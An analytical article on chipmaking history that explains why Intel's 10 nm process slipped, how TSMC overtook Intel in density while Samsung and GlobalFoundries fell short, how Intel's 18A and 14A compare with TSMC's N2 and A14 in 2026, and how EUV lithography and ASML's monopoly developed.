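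The first 14 nm processors came out in September 2014. Most devices using them did not appear until the first half of 2015, according to *Intel's 10nm Cannonlake Chips Won't Arrive Until Second Half Of 2017* (Tom's Hardware). Intel had been taking longer to move to each new process. According to Fortune (2017), it took 27 months to go from 45 nm to 32 nm, 28 months to go from 32 nm to 22 nm, and 30 months to go from 22 nm to 14 nm. Yields remained low after the 14 nm launch. According to *Intel's 10nm was definitely NOT too ambitious*, a technical post on the AnandTech forum, Intel needed about two more years to bring the 14 nm yield up to that of the 22 nm process, because double patterning made problems slower to fix.

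### What the 10 nm process required

Intel responded to the longer intervals between generations by raising density more in each one, an approach it called "hyper scaling". To keep density doubling every two years, a generation that takes three years has to raise it 2.8-fold. Mistry's target for 10 nm was a 2.7-fold increase, from 37.5 to 100.8 MTr/mm². He said that the larger jump would make up for the longer wait and keep the average rate the same.

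About half of the improvement came from ordinary shrinking. The height of a standard cell fell from 399 to 272 nm, and the spacing between gates, which sets the cell's width, fell from 70 to 54 nm. Multiplying the two ratios gives

0.68 × 0.77 = 0.53,

so the same logic would fit into 53% of the area. Intel then added two ways of saving space without making the features smaller. The single dummy gate at the cell's edge saved about 20% of the area, and moving the gate's contact saved about 10%. The result is

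0.53 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.38,

close to the 0.37 that Mistry gave. The inverse of 0.37 is 2.7.

Intel had to do all this without EUV, using light with a wavelength of 193 nm, so it relied on self-aligned patterning. The factory prints a line, coats both sides of it with a thin film and then removes the line, leaving two narrow walls. This halves the pitch, from a minimum of about 80 nm to about 40 nm. Quadruple patterning repeats the procedure on the new walls, halving the pitch again to about 20 nm. Further printing steps cut the resulting stripes into separate wires.

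The tightest wires in Intel's 10 nm process had a pitch of 36 nm, just too small for double patterning, so Intel became the first company to use quadruple patterning for wiring. TSMC chose a pitch of 40 nm for its 7 nm process and could stay with double patterning.

Each extra step can misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. Brian Krzanich, Intel's chief executive from 2013 to 2018, told analysts in April 2018 that some features needed as many as six patterning steps. As a rough illustration, if each step leaves 97% of chips undamaged, six steps on a single layer leave 83% undamaged. At 90% per step, 53% survive. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 10nm Is Broken, Delayed Until 2019* reported that multi-patterning was producing too many defects for Intel to make 10 nm chips at a reasonable cost.

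Intel also switched some of its finest wires from copper to cobalt. Copper needs a lining to stop it from leaking into the surrounding material, and in a very narrow wire the lining takes up so much room that the resistance rises sharply. Cobalt works better at that size, but factories had decades of experience with copper and very little with cobalt. *Intel's 10nm was definitely NOT too ambitious* suggests that cobalt was one of the two main causes of the delay, and also the reason Intel wanted 36 nm wires in the first place, but describes this as a guess.

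Moving the gate contact was more obviously risky. A contact is a vertical plug that connects the transistor to the wires above. Manufacturers used to place the gate's contact off to one side, where a small misalignment did little harm. Intel put it directly over the working part of the transistor, close to the source and drain contacts, where a slightly misplaced plug can cause a short circuit. This could plausibly have lowered yield, but the evidence that it delayed the 10 nm process is even weaker than the evidence that cobalt did.

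### Promises and launches

Accounts of the 10 nm delay range from three years to five, mostly because they measure from different target dates. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel Hits Snag On The Way To Next-Generation Chips* mentions an early estimate of 2015. AnandTech says volume production was originally scheduled for late 2016, and IPS News' *Arm Macs and AMD rising* also says the first chips were due in 2016. MarketWatch's *How did Intel lose its Silicon Valley crown?* (2020) calls it a delay of nearly four years. The delay was a little under three years if measured from late 2016 to August 2019, when 10 nm laptops first sold in quantity.

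The chips Intel showed during development add to the confusion. Krzanich presented a working laptop with a 10 nm chip on stage in January 2017. Fortune (2017) reported that the laptop briefly played an Intel commercial before someone took it away.

| Date | What Intel promised or delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | 10 nm volume production in late 2016 | AnandTech |
| July 2015 | Volume production in the second half of 2017 | AnandTech |
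| January 2017 | First chips to ship by the end of 2017 | Fortune |
| March 2017 | "On track" to start manufacturing in the second half of 2017 | Mistry |
| April 2018 | Volume production moved from the second half of 2018 into 2019 | Tom's Hardware |
| Mid-2018 | Cannon Lake, the first 10 nm chip, in a handful of cheap computers | IPS News |
| August 2019 | Ice Lake, the first 10 nm chip in quantity, for laptops only | IPS News |
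| July 2020 | The next process, 7 nm, delayed by at least six months | MarketWatch |

Intel's 2.7-fold step took almost five years, measured from September 2014 to August 2019. That is a doubling every 3.4 years, whereas the larger step was meant to preserve a doubling about every two years.

Intel's first 10 nm chips were not clearly better than its 14 nm chips, which it had spent the extra years improving. Its top desktop chip had gone from four cores at up to 4.2 GHz to ten cores at up to 5.3 GHz, still on 14 nm. The first 10 nm chips ran at lower clock speeds, and in mid-2020 Intel still had no 10 nm processor for desktop computers.

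Intel's 7 nm process had once been due in 2018. In mid-2019 Bob Swan, who had succeeded Krzanich as chief executive, promised it within two years. A year later Intel announced a further delay and said that it might pay an outside manufacturer to make parts of its first 7 nm product.

### Was the target too ambitious?

Swan blamed the 10 nm delay on Intel's ambition. At a conference in 2019, he said that Intel had always aimed to beat the usual doubling of density, and had raised its targets just as the work was getting harder. IPS News quotes him as saying, "We prioritized performance at a time when predictability was really important". AleksandarK, in *Intel's CEO Blames 10 nm Delay on being "Too Aggressive"*, reports that Swan promised to return to the usual doubling at 7 nm.

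Swan was not defending his own decision when he said Intel had tried too hard, because he joined the company only in 2016, after others had set the target. Still, that explanation is flattering, and a chief executive has every reason to prefer it. Bohr's admission counts for more because he had much more to do with the target. When he retired in 2019, he told a newspaper that Intel had "kind of overshot" with 10 nm.

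*Intel's 10nm was definitely NOT too ambitious* argues the opposite, by comparing the dimensions of Intel's 10 nm process with those of TSMC's 7 nm process:

| | Intel 10 nm | TSMC 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 54 nm | 54 nm |
| Fin pitch | 34 nm | 30 nm |
| Tightest wire pitch | 36 nm | 40 nm |
| Cell height | 272 nm | 240 nm |

Without Intel's two space-saving techniques, TSMC's cell is 12% smaller than Intel's. The single dummy gate reduces the area of Intel's logic by 20% and the new contact position by a further 10%, which makes it about 23% denser than TSMC's. The author thinks that the density target did not cause the failure, because TSMC was already producing in volume in 2018 with cells that Intel supposedly found too small to make, Samsung also used the single dummy gate, and the new contact position saved only 10%. The author instead suspects the quadruple-patterned wires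 and the cobalt.

This is a good argument against the version of Swan's account in which Intel's features were simply too small, but it is weaker against the rest. A technique that saves only 10% of the area can still be very hard to manufacture. Comparing the finished processes also leaves out how each company got there. Intel attempted a 2.7-fold increase in density in one step. TSMC made the same increase in two steps of about 1.65-fold each, from about 29 MTr/mm² at 16 nm to 48 at 10 nm and then to roughly 78 at 7 nm, so it could fix one set of problems before taking on the next.

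The analyst Nathan Brookwood told MarketWatch that Intel may have put too many changes into its 14 nm and 10 nm processes at once. When a process with many new parts goes wrong, engineers struggle to find out which part is responsible. Quadruple-patterned wires, cobalt, the new contacts, the single dummy gate and taller, closer fins are five changes, which can interact in ten different pairs. On this account, the density target still matters because Intel needed several of the changes to reach it, but the number of new techniques caused the problems. This seems the most likely explanation. Of the five changes, Krzanich publicly connected only patterning with the yield problems.

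### EUV, tied designs and management

EUV was never a realistic option for a process due in 2016, although critics also fault Intel for not waiting for it. It could have printed the tightest wires in far fewer steps, but TSMC's first 7 nm process did not use it either. TSMC's EUV version entered volume production in 2019, and TSMC describes it as the first EUV process that any foundry offered commercially. If Intel had waited, it would probably have launched in 2019 at the earliest, the year it launched anyway. Intel could more easily have relaxed the wire pitch from 36 to 40 nm and kept double patterning, as TSMC did.

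Intel's 7 nm process was also late, even though Intel had lowered its target to a doubling and planned to use EUV. The trouble at 10 nm may have contributed, since engineers still repairing one process have less time for the next. Even so, ambition and the lack of EUV can't fully explain Intel's delays.

The 10 nm delay was so damaging because Intel designed each new processor for a particular process. When 10 nm slipped, the processors designed for it had to wait too, and Intel kept selling variations on older 14 nm designs. In December 2018 it promised to separate its designs from its processes as far as possible. Moving the designs to another manufacturer would also have been difficult. According to Tom's Hardware's *The pains of Intel*, Intel's older processes work only with its own design software, while foundries use industry-standard tools.

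Management's share of the blame is harder to judge. In April 2016 Intel cut 12,000 jobs, 11% of its workforce, and its long-serving manufacturing chief, Bill Holt, retired that year. Dan Hutcheson, who runs VLSI Research, told MarketWatch that Intel's great advantage had been its ability to manage research and development, and that such departures may have left a gap. But the 14 nm process was already late in 2014, and Intel announced the first 10 nm delay in July 2015, nine months before the job cuts. The cuts and departures may have slowed Intel's efforts to fix the process, but they cannot have caused the original delays.

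A shortage of money doesn't look like the cause either, since Intel planned to spend $15 billion on factories and equipment in 2020 alone. Complacency in the manufacturing group also seems unlikely, because a complacent group would hardly have chosen a 2.7-fold target. People who blame complacency point out that Intel's mainstream desktop chips stayed at four cores from the 65 nm generation to 14 nm, which is a fair criticism of the products.

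### What outsiders could see

Outsiders could see the difficulty early but could not tell how serious it was. Anyone who read Bohr's 2012 interview knew that Intel was nearing the limits of single patterning, and by the end of 2014 they also knew that the first process to need double patterning was about a year late. Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Finally Comes Clean on 10-Nanometer Manufacturing Issues* recalls that the press speculated about a 10 nm delay before Intel admitted one, partly because news of an extra family of 14 nm processors had leaked. When Krzanich confirmed the delay in July 2015, he attributed it to harder lithography and a growing number of multi-patterning steps, according to CRN's *Moore's Law Delay*.

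In mid-2015 a careful observer could have expected further delays, but that Intel would need four more years was much harder to predict. When 22 nm was still Intel's newest process, Bohr had said of 10 nm in Semimd's *Deep Inside Intel*, "I know we have a solution", and his record up to then gave people good reason to believe him.

Outsiders could check the density of Intel's 10-nanometre process, but they did not know its yield. When TechInsights took apart a Cannon Lake processor, it reported the full 100.8 MTr/mm² that Intel had targeted, according to TechPowerUp. A chart that plots each process from its first sale would therefore put Intel back in the lead in mid-2018, when it could barely make the chips. A chart based on volume production would show TSMC ahead until at least August 2019.

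Cannon Lake showed indirect signs of the low yield. Intel sold it only in a few low-end machines, with its graphics section switched off. Chipmakers often disable a faulty section so that they can sell the rest of the chip, so this suggested that fully working chips were scarce. On the April 2018 call in which Krzanich moved volume production into 2019, he also said that Intel was already shipping 10 nm products and had process leadership. Intel was shipping them, but only in low volume. The leadership claim was false if leadership means making the best transistors in volume, since TSMC's 7 nm process entered volume production that same month.

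## How TSMC passed Intel and where the two stand in 2026

When TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in April 2018, its customers had already finished 18 chip designs for the process (Shilov 2018, *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*). TSMC expected more than 50 by the end of that year (TSMC, *An Innovation Pioneer*). Intel was still struggling to make its own 10 nm chips. TSMC had advanced in fairly small steps and put off most of the new techniques that Intel tried all at once.

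### TSMC's processes from 16 nm to 2 nm

TSMC shortens its process names to a letter and a number, so N7 is its 7 nm process. A plus sign or a second letter marks a revised version.

| Process | Volume production | Logic density (MTr/mm²) | First large customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | third quarter of 2015 | about 29 | Apple |
| 10 nm | 2017 | 48 | Apple |
| N7 | April 2018 | 91 | Apple |
| N7+ | second quarter of 2019 | about 109 | Huawei |
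| N5 | April 2020 | 138 | Apple |
| N3 | December 2022 | above 200 | Apple |
| N3E | fourth quarter of 2023 | 216 | Apple |
| N2 | fourth quarter of 2025 | about 236 | Apple and AMD |

The first two densities are Intel's estimates for TSMC's processes. For N7, WikiChip, an online encyclopedia of chips, calculates 91.2 MTr/mm². Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* applies Bohr's formula to the dimensions of TSMC's cells and gets 90.6. Multiplying Intel's figure for TSMC's 10 nm process by the 1.6-fold gain that TSMC claimed gives only 77 or 78, but the cell dimensions are better evidence. By the higher estimates, even if Intel's 10 nm process had arrived on time, it would have been only 1.1 times as dense as N7, a lead of less than four months.

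Chips made on TSMC's N5 process were less dense than analysts had estimated from the company's claims. TSMC advertised density gains over N7 of up to 1.84-fold, and analysts multiplied such claims by the N7 density to get about 171 MTr/mm². Then Apple announced the first N5 chip, with 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm². Angstronomics later measured the cells of a similar Apple chip in electron microscope images and calculated 137.6 MTr/mm², or 1.52 times the N7 density. TSMC had based its claims on the area of a complete processor core, which engineers can lay out more or less tightly. Using the estimate of 171 would put TSMC 18 months ahead of Intel in 2020, compared with 11 months using the measured density.

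Estimates for N2 differ even more. TechInsights put it at 313 MTr/mm², according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density Impacted by BSPDN* (2025) reports 236. The cell dimensions favour the lower figure for a comparison over time. TrendForce gives N2 a cell height of 138 and a gate pitch of 45, and WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gives N3E 143 nm and 48 nm. Multiplying out,

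(143 × 48) ÷ (138 × 45) = 1.11,

so N2 should be about 11% denser than N3E, or close to 238 MTr/mm².

### How TSMC spread out the risk

According to WikiChip, TSMC meant its 10 nm process to be a short-lived learning node on the way to N7. In N7, TSMC used quadruple patterning only for the fins, not for the wiring. TSMC and Intel both used cobalt in the contacts that reach down to the transistor, but Intel also used it in some of the finest wires.

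TSMC introduced EUV gradually. The first version of N7 didn't use it. N7+ used it on four layers, which raised density by about 20% but required customers to lay out their designs again. Customers who didn't want to do that could use N7P, which ran about 7% faster than N7 at the same power and kept its design rules. TSMC also planned N6 for the end of 2020, with 18% more density than N7 and compatible design rules. If EUV had worked poorly, TSMC would still have had a working 7 nm process to improve and sell to its customers.

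N5 relied on EUV much more heavily. WikiChip's *5 nm lithography process* estimates that 11 to 13 EUV masks replaced about 35 of the older kind. The whole process needed about 81 masks instead of 115. TSMC waited until N5, when EUV had made the patterning easier, to place contacts directly over the working part of the transistor and narrow the gap between neighbouring cells. Intel had attempted both at 10 nm, along with quadruple-patterned wires.

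This schedule followed the yearly cycle of phone launches. N7 and N5 each entered volume production in April, about five months before Apple's usual autumn launch. Apple wanted a better chip every year and bought large numbers of them, which gave TSMC a fixed deadline and a customer for its earliest output. The large orders also gave TSMC's engineers more wafers to learn from. Intel could have had some of this business. *Is Intel Back?* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2024) recounts that Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, turned down the contract for the iPhone's processor because he feared low margins and underestimated how many Apple would need.

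TSMC overreached once, with its first 3 nm process, N3B. The process needed about 25 EUV layers by WikiChip Fuse's estimate, nearly 80% more than N5. It was expensive, it arrived at the very end of 2022, and its memory cells were barely smaller than N5's. A second design, N3E, cut the number of EUV layers to about 19 by relaxing some dimensions. TSMC started volume production of N3E in the fourth quarter of 2023, and most customers were to use that version. Like Intel with its 10 nm process, TSMC had set a target that was hard to manufacture, but it had a more practical replacement within a year.

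### How large the leads were

The following table shows the highest logic density each firm had in volume production. It also expresses the density gap between TSMC and Intel in months, assuming that density doubles every two years.

| Date | Intel | TSMC | Samsung | TSMC ÷ Intel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 37.5 | about 29 | about 29 | 0.77 | Intel ahead by 9 months |
| End of 2018 | 37.5 | 91 | 50 or more | 2.4 | TSMC ahead by 31 months |
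| End of 2019 | 101 | about 109 | about 95 | 1.1 | TSMC ahead by 3 months |
| End of 2020 | 101 | 138 | 127 | 1.4 | TSMC ahead by 11 months |
| End of 2023 | 123 | 216 | 137 | 1.8 | TSMC ahead by 19 months |
| 2026 | about 184 | about 236 | about 180 | 1.3 | TSMC ahead by 9 months |

The gap swings widely because firms release processes at different times. TSMC's advantage at the end of 2018 almost disappeared when Intel's 10 nm laptop chips arrived, then returned eight months later with N5. Patel and colleagues, who count generations, describe Intel as going from a steady three-year lead to two years behind by 2020. Intel was then just starting to use its equivalent of a 2018 process, while TSMC was shipping the next generation.

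TSMC's lead over the second-place chipmaker was sometimes much smaller than the table suggests. At the end of 2020, Samsung was second, and TSMC's process was only 1.09 times as dense as Samsung's, a lead of three months. But Samsung's chips were slower and used more power.

Density also depends on the type of cell. The table uses each firm's densest cells, but chipmakers also offer larger ones that switch faster. AnandTech's *Intel's 10nm Cannon Lake Silicon Design* lists three types for Intel's 10 nm process, at 101, 81 and 67 MTr/mm². Intel 4, the company's newest process in 2023, came only with fast cells, at 123 MTr/mm². The fast cells of TSMC's N3E had almost the same density, at 124, so Intel had caught up in those cells, but not in production volume. Patel and colleagues estimated that Intel had used fewer than 20,000 wafers in a year for its first Intel 4 product, while Apple alone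 had capacity for more than 45,000 a month at TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm generations.

TSMC's lead can also be measured by how long Intel took to reach a density that TSMC already offered. Intel passed N7 after 16 months, in August 2019. Matching N5 took about four years. Intel 3 reached customers in 2024. *Intel publishes 18A PPA improvements* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that its successor, 18A, is at least 30% denser, which puts Intel 3 at no more than about 142 MTr/mm². Three years after the launch of N3E, Intel has still not matched its density. A density gap of 1.3 times now takes much longer to close than it used to, because density is improving so slowly.

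### Did TSMC jump ahead?

In arguments about AI, a "local jump" means that one participant suddenly gets far ahead of the others. The table seems to show one. In three years, TSMC's density rose from 0.77 to 2.4 times Intel's, while Intel's stayed the same.

Over a longer period, TSMC's progress looks ordinary. Its 20 nm process, in early 2014, had about the same density as its 16 nm process. From the 20 nm process to N5, in April 2020, density rose 4.8-fold in about 75 months, or a doubling every 33 months. This matches the long-run average that Burg and Ausubel found for Intel. Just before its trouble began, Intel had moved faster, doubling density every 23 months between its 45 nm process in November 2007 and its 14 nm process in September 2014. Intel's next doubling took 41 months.

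TSMC passed Intel mainly because Intel stalled. If Intel had slowed after 2014 only to TSMC's pace of one doubling every 33 months, it would have reached about 92 MTr/mm² in April 2018, level with N7, and about 150 in April 2020, slightly ahead of N5. At its own earlier pace, it would have been far ahead of TSMC.

TSMC had one burst of rapid progress, between 2015 and 2018, when it more than tripled its transistor density, doubling it every 19 months. Just before that, it had changed the shape of its transistors without making them denser. Fred Chen, a moderator of the SemiWiki forum, plotted TSMC's later steps and found that density less than doubled from 7 to 5 nm, rose by a smaller factor at 3 nm and barely rose after that. This record is inconsistent with TSMC accelerating away from its rivals.

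The frontier line barely changed course when TSMC took the lead from Intel. It rose from Intel's 37.5 MTr/mm² in September 2014 to TSMC's 91 in April 2018, doubling about every 34 months. "Local jump" is therefore a fairly good description of the large, quick change in the two firms' relative position, but not of anything that happened to TSMC's technology. The case is good evidence that a steady trend can hide a large gap, but poor evidence that one firm can suddenly improve much faster than everybody else.

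### Why Samsung did not take the lead

Samsung also had money and factories, and it was often early with new technology. It shipped FinFETs before TSMC did. In 2017 it planned to use EUV in its 7 nm process from the start, and WikiChip expected it to be the first company to adopt the technology. EUV was late, so Samsung added an 8 nm process without it to fill the gap. By WikiChip's dates, Samsung's 7 nm process went into production in April 2019, a year after TSMC's N7. TSMC's EUV version followed within about three months. Because Samsung had made 7 nm depend on EUV, TSMC had no competitor at that density for a year.

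Samsung then closed much of its density gap with TSMC. Angstronomics calculates that Samsung's 4 nm process came within 1% of N5's density, but it arrived 16 months later, with reportedly low yields and in far smaller quantities. Its speed and power use had improved only a little since Samsung's 7 nm process.

Samsung was first again at 3 nm, starting production of gate-all-around transistors in mid-2022. In this design, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet instead of covering three sides of a fin. TSMC kept fins at 3 nm and adopted the new design at N2, more than three years after Samsung. Gwennap thought at the time that the new transistor gave Samsung "a clear lead", but by 2024 Patel and colleagues thought Samsung was floundering after its rush to be first.

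Yield was one reason. Even in 2026, after several years of experience with these transistors, Samsung's 2 nm process yields 50–60%, according to TechInsights' *2nm Semiconductor Process Comparison*. At a yield of 55%, each working chip costs about 1.45 times as much as it would at 80%. Low yield also makes it less certain that a customer will get enough chips in time to launch a phone. TSMC adopted two major transistor changes later than Samsung but still led, because it could supply its customers with enough good chips.

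TSMC's cautious method was not enough for GlobalFoundries. In 2017, GlobalFoundries planned a 7 nm process much like TSMC's N7, which would use multi-patterning first and EUV later. It promised 2.8 times the density of its 14 nm process and mass production in 2019. In August 2018, it suspended work on 7 nm and all later processes. Patel and colleagues blame the loss of AMD, its main customer for advanced chips. They argue that every leading factory needs one very large customer to fill it and to try out each new process.

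### What Intel and TSMC are selling in 2026

TSMC's N2 process entered volume production on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC officially begins 2nm chip volume production in Q4 2025* (2025) reports. Intel's 18A process reached the market in early 2026 in Panther Lake, a laptop processor. Both processes use gate-all-around transistors. Unlike N2, 18A also has its power wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front.

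TSMC's N2 is clearly denser than Intel's 18A. TechInsights estimates 313 million transistors per square millimeter for N2 and 238 million for 18A, while TrendForce reports 236 million and 184 million. TechInsights's figures are about 30% higher for each process, but the ratio of N2 to 18A is almost the same, at 1.32 from TechInsights and 1.28 from TrendForce. TechInsights estimates that Samsung's 2 nm process is 3% less dense than 18A. Intel and TSMC have reported the same SRAM density for 18A and N2.

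The evidence on speed is mixed. Before either process was on sale, TechInsights expected 18A to be faster. HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 14A* (2026) gives Panther Lake a top speed of 5.10 GHz, against 4.93 GHz for Apple's A20 Pro and 5.0 GHz for a large AMD server chip. But a chip's clock speed depends heavily on its design, and Intel has always designed its processors to run at high frequencies. An image of what appears to be a note by the investment bank KeyBanc, describing a meeting with Naga Chandrasekaran, the head of Intel's foundry business, is less favorable to 18A. According to 金融界's *英特尔代工总经理被曝预计，Intel 14A与台积电A14性能差距在5%以内* (2026), the note places 18A's performance between TSMC's N3 and N2P, an improved version of N2. Intel has little reason to understate its own process to a bank, so the note's comparison deserves more weight than the clock speeds.

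Intel is also still catching up in yield. According to the KeyBanc note, it has 18A capacity of nearly 30,000 wafers a month and has to improve its yield on the large chips that data-centre companies want. An enhanced version, 18A-P, entered trial production in June and should deliver 9% more performance at the same power, according to Roach (2026), in *Intel's performance-enhanced 18A-P process enters risk production*. Its defect density is falling by 7–11% a month, which would amount to a fall of 58–75% if it continued for a year.

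TSMC's N2 customers include Apple and AMD, while Intel's main 18A product is one of its own chips. Soon after N2 entered production, Liang concluded in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA* that competitors' yields had left TSMC as the only supplier of 2 nm chips to outside customers.

### What Intel expects from 14A

Intel's next major process is 14A, and TSMC's is A14 (unrelated to Apple's A14 phone chip). In September 2026 Chandrasekaran was reported to expect 14A to come within 5% of A14's performance. Neither process is in volume production yet.

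The forecast can be checked against the gains each company has promised. HardverFokusz.hu reports a gain of 10–15% for A14, which puts it at 110–115 if N2's performance is 100, and a gain of 15–20% for 14A over 18A. If 18A performed as well as N2, 14A would be 0–9% faster than A14. For 14A to be 5% behind, 18A has to be 5–13% slower than N2. That fits the KeyBanc note and contradicts the idea that Intel is already ahead on speed. Shilov (2026), in *Intel expects 14A to be 'within 5%' the performance of TSMC's A14*, points to the same tension.

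A 5% deficit would still be a considerable recovery for Intel. TSMC expects to gain two to three times that much performance in a generation, which lasts about two and a half years, so Intel would be roughly 10 to 15 months behind.

Intel's timetable for its 14A process is uncertain because reports differ on what will start in 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028 as its sales rise*, reports that high-volume production is on track to start that year. But TechSpot's *Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia, and Qualcomm are all reportedly* (2026) reports that Intel plans early risk production in 2028, making trial chips to validate the process before volume production. Both could happen in the same year only if the trials went very smoothly. More encouragingly, Intel's finance chief said that 14A's defects were falling faster than on any process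 since 22 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*.

Intel's earlier forecasts give reason for caution. Gwennap reports that in 2022 Intel expected to ship its 2 nm generation in late 2024 and TSMC expected to ship its own in 2025. TSMC met its date, but Intel's 18A products came more than a year after Intel's target. Patel and colleagues report that in early 2024 Intel still expected 14A in about 2027, with an advantage over its rivals in density and wafer cost. Two years later, Intel expected 14A in 2028 and aimed to come within 5% of its rivals on performance.

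TSMC released a nearly final design kit for A14 in November 2026 and now promises 14% more speed or 23% less power than N2P, according to *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026). These figures are also company forecasts, but TSMC's record on N2 makes them easier to believe.

Whether Intel builds 14A in volume depends on customers. The investment bank Piper Sandler listed eight large companies evaluating the process: Amazon, Apple, AMD, Google, Tesla, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm. None had announced a commitment by late September 2026. Evaluating a process is a much smaller commitment than moving a product to it, and all eight have a reason to look, since Piper Sandler says TSMC's advanced capacity is sold out through 2028. The bank thinks Intel needs a major customer by early 2027. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said that without one it may not be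 economical to continue with 14A or anything after it. Some phone-chip designers also have concerns about power delivery from the back of the wafer, and *Intel eyes dual-side power in 1.4nm push against TSMC* (Lillian Chen, 2026) reports that Intel is considering a version that supplies power from both sides.

### Has anyone overtaken the leader from behind?

At the end of 2015, TSMC was about nine months behind Intel in density, and it had been almost four years behind with FinFETs, but by April 2018 it was ahead. This contradicts a claim sometimes made in online discussions of the chip industry, that no firm has ever overtaken the process leader. TSMC had probably been ahead of Intel once before, at 130 nm, but Intel retook the lead at 90 nm.

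The claim holds up better if narrowed to say that the lead changes only when the leader falls behind schedule and a rival is close enough to benefit. TSMC overtook Intel after Intel fell behind, and Samsung has not overtaken TSMC, which has mostly kept to its schedule.

Returning after dropping out also seems to be very hard. GlobalFoundries has not resumed work on leading processes since 2018. Intel fell years behind but never stopped developing new processes, so a recovery at 14A would show that a former leader can come back from far behind, but not that a firm can return after quitting. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, is attempting something harder by trying to enter at the front without having made the previous generations. Its planned 2 nm process would be about as dense as TSMC's N2 (237 MTr/mm² versus 236, according to TrendForce's report), but Rapidus still has to make it in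 volume.

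## How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

Any firm that wants to make 2 nm chips, including Rapidus, has to buy its EUV machines from ASML. Gizmodo's *How the Biggest Monopoly in AI Is Keeping Its Throne*, drawing on a 2026 Bloomberg profile, puts ASML's share of the EUV market at 100%. ASML's lead in EUV can't be measured the way Intel's and TSMC's leads can, because no other firm makes the machines.

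ASML took about twenty years to become the only maker of EUV machines, and it did little of the early work. American and Japanese laboratories developed the idea, chipmakers paid for much of the research, and ASML's rivals dropped out.

### Why shorter wavelengths print finer lines

Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, and the finer the pattern, the wider it spreads. Optics can reproduce the pattern only if they catch enough of that light. There are two ways to print finer lines: use light with a shorter wavelength, which spreads less, or use optics that gather a wider cone of light. Engineers express the width of the cone as the numerical aperture, or NA. The formula is

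smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA.

The smallest feature is half the pitch, so 40 nm features have a pitch of 80 nm. The factor k₁ covers everything else that affects the image, such as the resist, the mask and the angle of the light. For evenly spaced lines in a single exposure, it can't go below 0.25. Setting k₁ to 0.3 for each type of machine gives:

- 193 nm immersion, with an NA of 1.35: 0.3 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 43 nm
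- EUV, with an NA of 0.33: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 = 12 nm
- High-NA EUV, with an NA of 0.55: 0.3 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 = 7.4 nm

The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* gives the smallest features as 38 nm for machines using 193 nm light and 8 nm for High-NA machines. Those figures imply a k₁ of 0.27 for the 193 nm machines and 0.33 for High-NA. The 38 nm limit also agrees with Bohr's 2012 figure of 80 nm for the smallest pitch Intel could print in a single exposure.

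EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light it replaced, but it prints features only about 3.5 times finer because EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light. High-NA machines gather a wider cone, which recovers some of the lost resolution.

EUV light prints finer features than the older deep-ultraviolet light, so chips need fewer lithography steps. ASML estimates that a 7 nm chip needs nine steps with EUV and 34 with deep ultraviolet, according to VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (2024).

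### Inside an EUV machine

The machine makes its light from molten tin. It fires 50,000 droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, each about 30 micrometres across. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a stronger pulse then vaporises it. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at nearly 220,000°C, about 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun. The plasma gives off the EUV light.

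Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine keeps the light in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Ordinary mirrors barely reflect EUV light. An EUV mirror has dozens of very thin alternating layers, usually of molybdenum and silicon, and each boundary between layers reflects a little. Manufacturers space the layers so that these weak reflections add up. The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. If one were the size of Germany, its bumps would be only millimetres high, according to Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*.

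A curved mirror collects the light from the plasma, and other mirrors shape the beam and direct it onto the mask. The mask is also a mirror, and a light-absorbing material on its surface forms the circuit pattern. More mirrors then shrink the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focus it on the wafer.

Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. After ten reflections, the share that remains is

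0.7¹⁰ = 0.028,

or just under 3%. The source has to produce about 35 times as much light as the wafer receives. Every two extra mirrors halve the light again, so designers can't simply add mirrors to get a sharper image.

Weak light sources held EUV back for years because a source's power determines how many wafers a machine can print in an hour. The resist needs a certain amount of energy, so if the light is half as strong, each exposure takes twice as long. A machine that prints fine lines is still no use to a factory if it is too slow. In about 2014, ASML and TSMC were trying to print 500 wafers a day for a month, which is 21 an hour. ASML now rates its best standard EUV machine at 230 an hour, up from 160 for the previous model, although the rating excludes time lost to repairs. At 230 an hour, the machine takes about 16 seconds and some 780,000 tin droplets to print one layer on a wafer.

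Engineers could not solve the problem just by vaporising more tin, because debris from the droplets settles on the collecting mirror and dulls it. The weak first pulse helped by shaping the droplet so that the main pulse turned more of its energy into useful light. ASML and TSMC also redesigned the droplet generator. The new droplets were about half the size but gave as much light and left much less debris, so the mirror needed replacing less often.

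### The American consortium and its members

Few people took EUV seriously at first. Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented an early EUV image in 1986, and his audience seemed unwilling to believe it. That year, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed similar work to the US government. According to VerWey, the reviewers replied that chips would never need features as small as 100 nm.

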